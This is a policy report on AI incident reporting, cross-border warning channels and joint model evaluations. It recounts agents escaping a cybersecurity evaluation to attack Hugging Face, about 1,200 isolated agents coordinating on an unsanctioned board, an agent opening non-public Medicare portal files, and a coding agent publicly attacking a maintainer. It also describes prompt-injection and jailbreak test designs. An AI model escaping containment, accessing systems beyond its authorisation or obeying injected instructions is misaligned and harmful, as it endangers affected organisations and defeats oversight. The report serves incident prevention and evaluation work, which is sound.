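Two cases received an alert. In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's reported use of AI for targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

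The same team chose the cases, designed the criteria and judged the results, so the test is better evidence of where the rules fail than of how often they fail. The paper is also inconsistent about two of the five escalations. It reports that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test once the team grouped related incidents, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. On a strict reading, those two would not have escalated.

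Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four causes. The first is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see the danger but not the victims. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, for which countries must report even a single case.

Assessing each incident alone can also understate harm. One fake image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together are much worse. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes financial firms add up computer failures that share a root cause.

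Some thresholds are also legal tests that engineers cannot apply. For example, a developer cannot search its logs for an "infringement of obligations under Union law". The finance rules instead use figures that a firm can check, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or an outage of more than 24 hours.

The last cause is that rules written for single events do not fit ongoing harms. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Depending on the threshold, an event-based rule would require a report on such a figure every week or never. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and reporting unusual changes from it, as banks do with fraud losses.

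A pilot can fix the first three causes by rewriting its reporting trigger and form. Fixing the fourth requires agreed categories and data collected over a long period from several developers, which is probably too much for one year.

### The Hugging Face break-in, date by date

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test because the facts emerged slowly. Gomez and colleagues did not include it in their ten cases, so the judgements below are not theirs. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, then taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried it out. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned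 board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

| Criterion | 16 July | 20 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was a cause | OpenAI had not linked its agents to the attack | Likely | Confirmed |
| Field excluded | No | No | No |
| Immediate escalation | Unclear | Yes, loss of developer control | Yes |
| Root cause shared with other incidents | None known | None known | Yes, probably |
| Type and severity of harm | Intrusion, severity unclear | Intrusion, severity unclear | Intrusion, probably below level 4 |
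| Containment needs several countries | Unclear | Probably not, since OpenAI could stop its agents | Probably not |
| Permanent harm across borders | Unclear | None shown | None shown |
| Near miss that exposes a wider fault | Unclear | Yes, other developers run similar tests | Yes |
| **Result** | **Discard or wait** | **Escalate** | **Escalate** |

On 16 July, an assessor who knew only that someone had broken in would have had to discard the case at the flowchart's first question, as happened with the ricin plot. The flowchart has no option to keep a case open. A pilot should add one and set a date for reviewing each open case.

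On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A national office that had received reports of these breaches might have warned other developers before July that their test environments could also let models reach real systems. Anthropic would have had to notice the breaches in time, which a reporting rule cannot guarantee.

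Of California's reporting triggers, only the one on deception could apply to this case if nobody was injured and damage stayed far below $1 billion. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that used an unsanctioned message board had deceived their developer. The European Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better. Counting from 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. METR's detailed account came 37 days after OpenAI made the link, so any early report would have contained little detail.

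### The form and its deadlines

*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published by the OECD in February 2025, offers a common set of reporting fields that countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD started with 88 candidate criteria and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. A pilot that keeps the seven mandatory fields unchanged can later compare its cases with another country's, and it can leave the other 22 for a second report.

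The OECD drew its criteria from its own scheme for classifying AI systems, a public incident database, a product-recall portal and its incident monitor. None of these was designed for an agent that nearly breaks into a hospital, so a frontier AI pilot needs a few extra fields:

- what the reporter had authorised the agent to do, and what it did
- whether the event is still going on
- how confident the reporter is that AI was a cause
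- which logs the reporter has preserved
- who else might run a system with the same fault

Another source of fields is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed industry scheme for reporting AI security incidents. Its sponsors published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, less than a month after the Hugging Face attack. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Under the draft, reviewers would examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, the monitoring, the human operators and the suppliers. These categories would work well as tick-boxes for the cause of an incident.

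The first report has to be short, because the people who understand the incident are busy stopping it. SAFE's deadlines fall at four business days, 30 days and 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), and participants would have to keep detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure. A government pilot could borrow from both:

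| Report | When it is due | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 72 hours after the reporter has reason to think a trigger applies | The mandatory fields, whether the event continues, who else may be exposed, and a contact who answers |
| Follow-up | 30 days | The probable cause, preserved evidence and repairs so far |
| Closing report | 90 days | The confirmed cause, and what other operators should check |

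The first reporting deadline should be counted from when a firm suspects an incident, with no penalty if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. India's computer emergency response team allows six hours for some incidents. That may suit an attack in progress, but a firm reporting a near miss that quickly would probably have to leave most of the form blank. The pilot should also accept copies of reports filed under other laws, so that firms don't have to write up the same incident more than once.

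### Confidentiality and protection from penalties

A firm that reports a near miss volunteers evidence against itself. Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years, although its record covers pilots and airlines, not AI developers. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, and United had warned only its own pilots.

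The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976, and now receives roughly 100,000 in a typical year. Staff remove the reporter's identity before sharing anything. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

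An AI safety institute could play the role NASA plays in aviation incident reporting. Firms would find it easier to confide in an institute because it lacks enforcement powers, although this is a weakness when it tests models. The Linux Foundation also cites NASA's system as a model for SAFE, which would collect reports confidentially and without assigning blame.

Anonymity will be harder to protect with AI than in aviation, because aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots and there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. If an office warns that "a developer's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test", journalists may be able to identify the developer within an afternoon. It would be more honest to promise firms that the office will withhold technical details and commercial secrets than that nobody will guess their name. Officials also need to check whether freedom-of-information law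 or a court could force them to release a report.

India's 2025 governance guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. A separate committee on AI in Indian finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only India left out penalties on purpose. The database is not yet operating, so nobody knows whether the promise of no penalties would bring in reports.

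South Korea's 2026 guidance for financial companies calls for an immediate report when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen. It therefore covers some near misses and, unlike the European Code, does not require an assessment by the developer first. But the guidance is voluntary, applies only to the financial sector, and sets no consequences for failing to report.

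A pilot could reasonably copy the FAA's conditions. The office would promise not to use a prompt, good-faith report as grounds for a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or someone was badly hurt. Victims should keep their right to sue, and regulators should remain free to act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. A broader amnesty would let a careless firm protect itself simply by filing a report.

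### Reading the reports and answering them

A named person needs to read each report within one working day and decide whether anyone is in danger now. That person then compares the report with earlier ones to look for a shared cause. This comparison is the main thing a government can add, because a company sees only its own failures. Schwab and colleagues found no provision requiring anyone to combine reports from different developers.

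Handling reports takes more staff than organisers may expect. If 50 reports arrive each week and a first assessment takes 90 minutes, the office needs 75 hours a week, or about two full-time people, before anyone investigates a case. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running compulsory incident reporting would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. A pilot will cost far less, but a government that can pay for only one analyst should choose a reporting trigger that produces about 15 reports a week.

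If the office receives too many trivial reports, it can narrow the list of compulsory reports after three months and continue to accept optional ones. In the meantime, it should not let software discard reports that nobody has read, because a report that seems trivial may be the third to describe the same fault.

People who report incidents also need a response, or they may stop reporting. The office could tell each of them within two weeks whether it has seen similar cases and what it plans to do. A short monthly bulletin, with identifying details removed, would let other operators check their own systems. NASA publishes a bulletin like this for aircraft pilots.

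Too few reports are harder to notice than too many. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. To estimate how many incidents it is missing, an office can use a method that ecologists developed to count animals and epidemiologists use to count cases of disease. The method needs two separate lists of incidents, such as reports from developers and cases found by journalists and researchers. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m appear on both, the estimated total number of incidents is N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

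Suppose developers reported 30 incidents, outsiders found 20, and six were on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6, or 100. The two lists together contain 44 different incidents, so more than half of the estimated total would be on neither list. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only six. The formula also assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, a developer is more likely to report something that is already in the news, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

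The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because a rise could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous or that firms trust the office more. The office would do better to count the warnings that led another operator to change something, and to ask those operators what they changed and when. If no warning has led to a change after a year of steady reporting, the ministry should replace the people or methods used for analysis before it considers compulsory reporting.

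If a pilot receives almost no reports in a year, either few incidents happened or firms did not look for them. The reporting agreements can help distinguish the two by requiring a nil return for each quarter without incidents, in which a named employee states which logs the firm searched for the listed events and that it found none. Having to sign this statement also gives the employee a reason to make sure the search is done.

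## Warning other countries about incidents

Some reports that reach a national office will concern computers in another country. To pass them on, the office needs an incident channel, a standing line between governments for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A telephone number, a secure email address and a one-page form would be enough to set one up, but getting a warning to someone who can act on it in time is much harder.

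### From the developer to the affected organisation

Suppose a developer in country A finds that one of its AI agents has entered a hospital's network in country B. The developer reports this to the national office in A. A duty officer there checks that the event meets the trigger agreed with B and calls B's contact point, where another officer finds out who runs the hospital's systems and calls them. Any of these handovers may be delayed because someone is asleep, unsure of their authority or waiting for a lawyer.

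With a time limit on each step, the partners can see where a warning was delayed. The limits below are suggestions for a first year. The developer's limit runs from the first suspicion of an incident, as in the national pilot, and each later limit runs from when the warning arrives.

| Step | If the event may be continuing | If it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells its own government | 4 hours | 72 hours |
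| That government tells the foreign contact point | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| A person at the contact point replies | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| The contact point tells the affected organisation | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| The contact point reports back on what the organisation did | 24 hours | 14 days |

Under these limits, a warning would reach the hospital within eight hours if the agent might still be active, and within five days if not. A developer that already knows whom its agent has affected should also call them directly. A hospital switchboard operator may well mistake a call about a runaway AI agent for a scam, in which case the contact point can vouch for the caller. The contact point can also warn other hospitals that use the same software.

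### A message that fits on one page

A first warning should contain only what the recipient needs to act. The example below is an invented message that an American office could have sent to Australia about the Medicare portal case.

| Line | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Status | REAL EVENT, first message, reference 014 |
| What happened | An AI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare portal |
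| When | 18 June 2026 |
| Still continuing? | Believed not, and the developer is checking |
| Who is affected | The agency that runs the portal, possibly others |
| Cause and confidence | A private developer's agent (confirmed), reason unknown |
| Government involvement | No government directed the activity |
| Request | Preserve access logs from 18 June and check which files the agent opened |
| Sharing | Amber |
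| Next update | Within 24 hours, from a named officer on a direct number |

Rivals may send the message mainly for its line on government involvement, which would matter little between allies. Partners who work in different languages should number the standard answers so that nobody has to translate a term like "loss of control" in a hurry.

National cyber-response teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely sensitive information may be shared. Red information is for the named recipients only. Recipients may share amber information with people who need it in their organisation and among those it serves, and green information with the wider professional community. Anyone may see information marked clear. Most first warnings should be amber, because a contact point that receives a red one is not allowed to pass it to a hospital that needs it.

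The warning should leave out model details, the agent's instructions and any working attack method. The sender can usually describe the danger without including facts from intelligence sources. The developer should consent to this kind of sharing when it joins the national pilot, so that the duty officer does not have to reach its lawyers outside working hours.

### Keeping the line staffed and tested

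Keeping one person on the warning line at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five full-time staff once leave and sickness are counted. Few AI safety institutes could spare them, so a government would do better to put the line in an office that already works around the clock, such as its national cyber-response team, and keep an AI specialist on call. The duty officer needs written permission to send a first warning without asking a minister, because waiting for an answer could take longer than the two-hour limit.

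Partners should exchange a test message every month. The sender could include one invented case and ask whether the recipient would pass it on. The replies would show that a person read each message and would build a record of how the two sides interpret the trigger. Once a quarter, the contact point should forward the test to an organisation that has agreed to take part. If a partner misses two tests in a row, the heads of the two offices should speak within a week.

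Test alerts need clear labels so that countries can tell them from real ones. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted its neighbours to a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant, but used the wrong form and at first told Austria that the alert was an exercise. The leak was harmless, but the same mistake would have been harmful in a worse accident.

### The Medicare portal and the 84 days

*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The warning about the incident took 84 days.

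| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the agent opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face | 32 |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare event | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells Australia | 84 |

Most of the delay in telling Australia came before OpenAI knew about the event. The company took 44 to 74 days to discover it and another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia, depending on which day in August it found out.

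A warning channel could have shortened only the delay after the discovery. With the limits suggested above, Australia's contact point would have heard within four days, 6 to 36 days sooner than it did. Even in the best case, the warning would have come 48 days after the agent opened the files. It could still have helped, because organisations often delete detailed access logs after a few months, and without them Australia might never find out what the agent read.

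Better detection at OpenAI would have saved more time. From 20 July, the company had good reason to search its records for other escapes. A national reporting pilot could require such a search within two weeks of a first case, which would have made the deadline 3 August in this case.

An incident channel can help countries detect incidents if they use it to ask questions as well as send warnings. Suppose the portal's staff had noticed odd traffic in June. They would have had little reason to suspect an AI developer abroad, but Australia's contact point could have sent the internet addresses to its American counterpart and asked whether any developer recognised them. Searching logs for a known address is much easier than searching for an unknown mistake. This only works if the affected organisation notices something first.

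### The channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as groundwork for later talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and blames this mismatch for the conversation's drift to politics and trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the Chinese delegation wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

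The two governments returned to the subject on September 20, 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a regular dialogue and what Bessent called an "incident line". The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports.

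Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the countries promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another round of dialogue. The dialogue is to take place by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI.

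Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

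Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, raises the harder problem of who decides that an incident is serious. If the United States and China set their own thresholds, each could demand an explanation for events the other considers minor. According to the commentary, Beijing insists on equal treatment and has not yet clearly taken on the line, while Bessent leads for Washington. The commentary also cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, or about ten a day. A trigger that covered all of them would overload the line.

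Huxiu also relays a CNN report about a near miss. In spring 2026, an American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the story to the September agreement. If the report is accurate, it shows how much a warning channel depends on which events trigger its use. A channel for runaway agents would not cover a chatbot's mistake in an intelligence report, and no government would be keen to tell a rival that it had nearly boarded one of the rival's ships by mistake. A military line might suit the case better. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the two countries also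 agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries had agreed on a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not say what would trigger an alert or which office would handle it. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

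Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and Washington had not published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those would be, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later said on CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

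The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming on 24 November. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). By 24 November there was no public sign of an agreed trigger, a staffed desk or a test message. The governments may have arranged some of this privately, but on the public evidence the channel has not reached the first step of the coordination scale, which requires a record that the responsible official answered.

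### Arguments over the US–China line

Supporters of incident warnings mostly worry that one country could mistake an AI incident for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". He argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. A Chinese expert whose views the newsletter AI Safety in China summarises shares this concern. She considers a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic and prefers narrow measures such as incident communication and shared terminology.

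In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese experts met in Dubai for an unofficial dialogue and worked through scenario cases to clarify what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Officials could use similar cases in their first test messages, but they need more military ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

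An incident line may not help if one side refuses to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and China declined. Political disputes could interrupt an AI line too. Officials are preparing the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to UDN, and analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal were straining the détente. It would be safer to give the incident line its own staff and an explicit promise that it stays open during trade disputes. The Carnegie Endowment's advice to reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments also supports keeping AI safety separate from trade.

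A more serious doubt is that the sender might lie. A government that had ordered an intrusion could blame a runaway agent, and its message would sound the same as an honest one. The sender can make its message more believable by including details the recipient can check. For example, it could list the accounts and internet addresses the agent is using and announce that the developer will shut it down at 14:00, so that the recipient can see the traffic stop. This would show that the sender wants the intrusion to end, which is what the recipient most urgently needs to know, though it wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident.

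These doubts are a reason to run a narrow trial rather than none. A sensible first trigger for a warning would be an agent run from one country acting without authorisation on critical infrastructure in the other. Exchanging test messages using this trigger for twelve months would cost very little, and if one side stopped answering, both governments would find out before a crisis.

### The scientists' letter

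A communication line between two governments would not warn the other countries whose systems an agent might enter. In October 2026, about a month after OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for a wider arrangement in the form of an international body. It would keep a registry of incidents and set standards for containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside its authorised environment.

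A government sends a warning while someone can still limit the damage, and adds the incident to a registry later, when the facts are clearer, so that others can spot recurring faults. Kenya, for example, could learn from a registry even if no developer or foreign government had warned it.

The number of signatories shows how widely experts share the concern, but it is not evidence that such a body would work. Such a body would also take time to create. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, but its statute didn't take effect until July 1957. For now, the United States is unlikely to join a body that sets standards, because Trump opposes "globalist regulation".

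A registry on its own is easier to try. Three or four governments could keep a shared list of incidents for a year, adding each one within 30 days of closing the case. Each entry would give the cause and the repair but leave out the developer's secrets. At the end of the year, the governments would check whether any of them had found and fixed a fault at home because of another's entry. If none had, the argument for a permanent registry would be weaker, though a year with few incidents would not be enough to decide the question.

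### What older warning systems offer

Health, nuclear and cyber officials have run international warning systems for decades. Their experience shows where warning rules tend to fail, though it is not evidence about AI.

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If the event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask a government to confirm it. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff in China found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO used this power the next day to ask the Chinese authorities for information, which it received on 3 January. A channel for warning about AI incidents should include the same right to ask governments for confirmation,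 with a deadline for a first reply.

In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the coronavirus variant later called Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Its foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at sequencing viruses. Similarly, if a government reports an AI incident, its partners might block its companies' products. Partners in a pilot could promise to consult that government before doing so, except when they need to stop immediate harm.

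The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout two days later. Governments responded by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for their safety. The country must give them details including the time, place, likely cause and expected development of the accident. The convention also requires contact points that are available continuously, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises to check that these contact points respond.

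Even with the convention in force, no government reported a release when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in autumn 2017. Masson and colleagues concluded in the journal *PNAS* in 2019 that it had come from the southern Urals, probably from Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied this. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to notify. Governments could argue the same about AI incidents if the duty applied only to those with significant effects abroad. The convention's list of what a notification should contain and its round-the-clock contact points carry over well to AI, but the monitoring does not. Scientists can use weather records to trace radioactive dust to its source, whereas an AI agent working through rented servers may leave little sign of which country it came from.

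Cyber-response teams are the closest match, because they deal with the same networks that AI agents enter. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, important organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If the incident affects other member states, the national authority or response team must inform them without undue delay. The EU's response teams had their first big test in May 2017, under an earlier directive, when the WannaCry worm locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The teams exchanged technical details through their new network, but it is hard to show that this changed the outcome. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, did the most to slow the worm, by registering a web address he had found in its code.

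Estonia had a problem similar to Australia's in the same year. In February 2017, researchers told the chip maker Infineon about a flaw that affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia's cyber authority learned of it only on 30 August, from the researchers. Response teams can pass on only what they are told, so a channel between governments also needs agreements that require developers to report problems. With those in place, an AI pilot could send warnings through the existing cyber teams and spend its year adding what they lack: a trigger for warnings about AI agents and people who can interpret a developer's logs.

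## Running a joint evaluation exercise

In a joint evaluation exercise, bodies from several countries test the same model or agent using an agreed method and compare their results. Testing can sometimes reveal a weakness earlier than warnings between governments, which usually respond to something an AI system has already done.

Comparing different testers' results is difficult because a score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. The institutes' Network ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. The models they tested are now far behind the frontier, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the reasons competent testers got different results still apply.

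### From a decision to a published result

The organisers should begin with a decision that someone has to make. Suppose three governments must each decide by October whether to buy a particular AI agent to read letters from benefit claimants. The main risk is that a fraudster hides an instruction in a letter and the agent obeys it, sending out another claimant's bank details. The governments agree not to buy the agent if at least 5 percent of such attacks succeed.

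That limit determines how many test letters they need. If the agent resists every attack, the testers need 59 independent letters to be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 5 percent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 1 percent would take 299 letters. If even one attack succeeded, they would need more.

Testers may not have to go that far. According to AISI, France's national AI evaluation institute advises testers who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start with lightweight tests and go deeper only if those find something. If the agent leaks bank details in six of the first twelve letters, for example, testers don't need to run the other 47.

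The institutes next choose a model. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, is the easiest to use because every institute can run a copy without asking permission. Testing an unreleased model requires an access agreement. In both cases, the institutes must test the same version and run it the same way. Companies that host a model may compress its weights or limit how much text it can take in, and *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that this can change what the model can do.

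The institutes then agree on tasks, which they can write themselves or take from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The same guidance advises them to check that a benchmark measures what the decision depends on, and to avoid saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. They should also keep some questions private, since developers may have trained their models on public ones.

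Testers usually need to try several prompts and settings, and if they do this on the questions used for the final score, that score will overstate the model's ability. The guidance therefore suggests splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for a first look, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. To keep 59 letters for the final test, the three governments would have to write roughly 240. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be much smaller when the set of tasks is large.

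Before the real test, everyone should write down the model version, prompts, settings and scoring rule, and how they will report results that disappoint them. This step, called preregistration, stops an institute from changing its method after seeing a score it doesn't like.

Partners can divide the work by the languages their staff speak, or by domain, with one taking fraud and another cybersecurity. At least two institutes should run some of the same tasks. Otherwise nobody will know whether a low score in Korean comes from the language or from the Korean institute's computers. A small institute can borrow staff for this. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) records that Australia drew on a national research agency, a university institute and three outside testing groups for the July 2025 exercise.

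Each institute should do a short trial run first and keep full logs of what the model received and produced. After scoring, the partners should exchange code and logs for the tasks where their results differ most. They should settle those differences before publishing, or explain them.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute separates three audiences for the results. The public should learn the test's purpose, method and limits. Trusted governments can also receive sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of any weakness to fix it. The paper recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval is 74 to 89 percent, so a partner that measured 87 percent hasn't necessarily found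 a real difference.

### November 2024: three institutes and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, and their experts met weekly. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0). SQuAD2.0 includes questions with no answer, to test whether the model makes one up. The members accepted that both benchmarks were probably saturated, which matters little for a proof of concept.

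| Institute | Mathematics, percent correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to two technical choices. One was the limit on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A model that reasons step by step can run out of tokens before it reaches its answer. The other was output parsing, the way software picks the final answer out of the model's text. After the teams aligned both choices, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points without any change to the model.

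An error of that size can change what a government does. If the three had agreed to act on any model that scored 95 percent or more, Singapore would have done nothing based on its first result, while the United States would have acted. Britain's score would still have been just below the threshold after the debugging, so a sharp threshold needs a rule for results close to it.

The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause, which was how the teams prompted the model. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British team gave basic instructions, and Singapore gave basic instructions with four worked examples. The American F1 score was 9.4 points above the British one. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall (R), the share of the right answer that the model gives, as F1 =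 2PR / (P + R).

Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Neither team was wrong, because they were in effect answering different questions. A government worried about what a determined attacker could get out of a model needs strong elicitation, while one choosing software for clerks needs to know how the model performs with ordinary prompts. The members could not tell which part of the American approach helped, because the reasoning and the instructions changed together. They dealt with the gap between the teams' results by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies.

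Building on this, the Network later advised partners to always score answers in the same way. Whether they should also prompt the model in the same way depends on what they want to learn.

Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team gave the model examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

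### February 2025: ten languages and an automated grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which followed that suggestion. The members presented it in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers the exercise's two strands, one on languages and one on cybersecurity.

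For the language strand, the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, although the members used only part of it for some languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The members newly translated more than 6,000 prompts.

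Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model then graded each response as acceptable or not, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. People who knew the language also graded the responses. When the two grades differed, the human grade took precedence.

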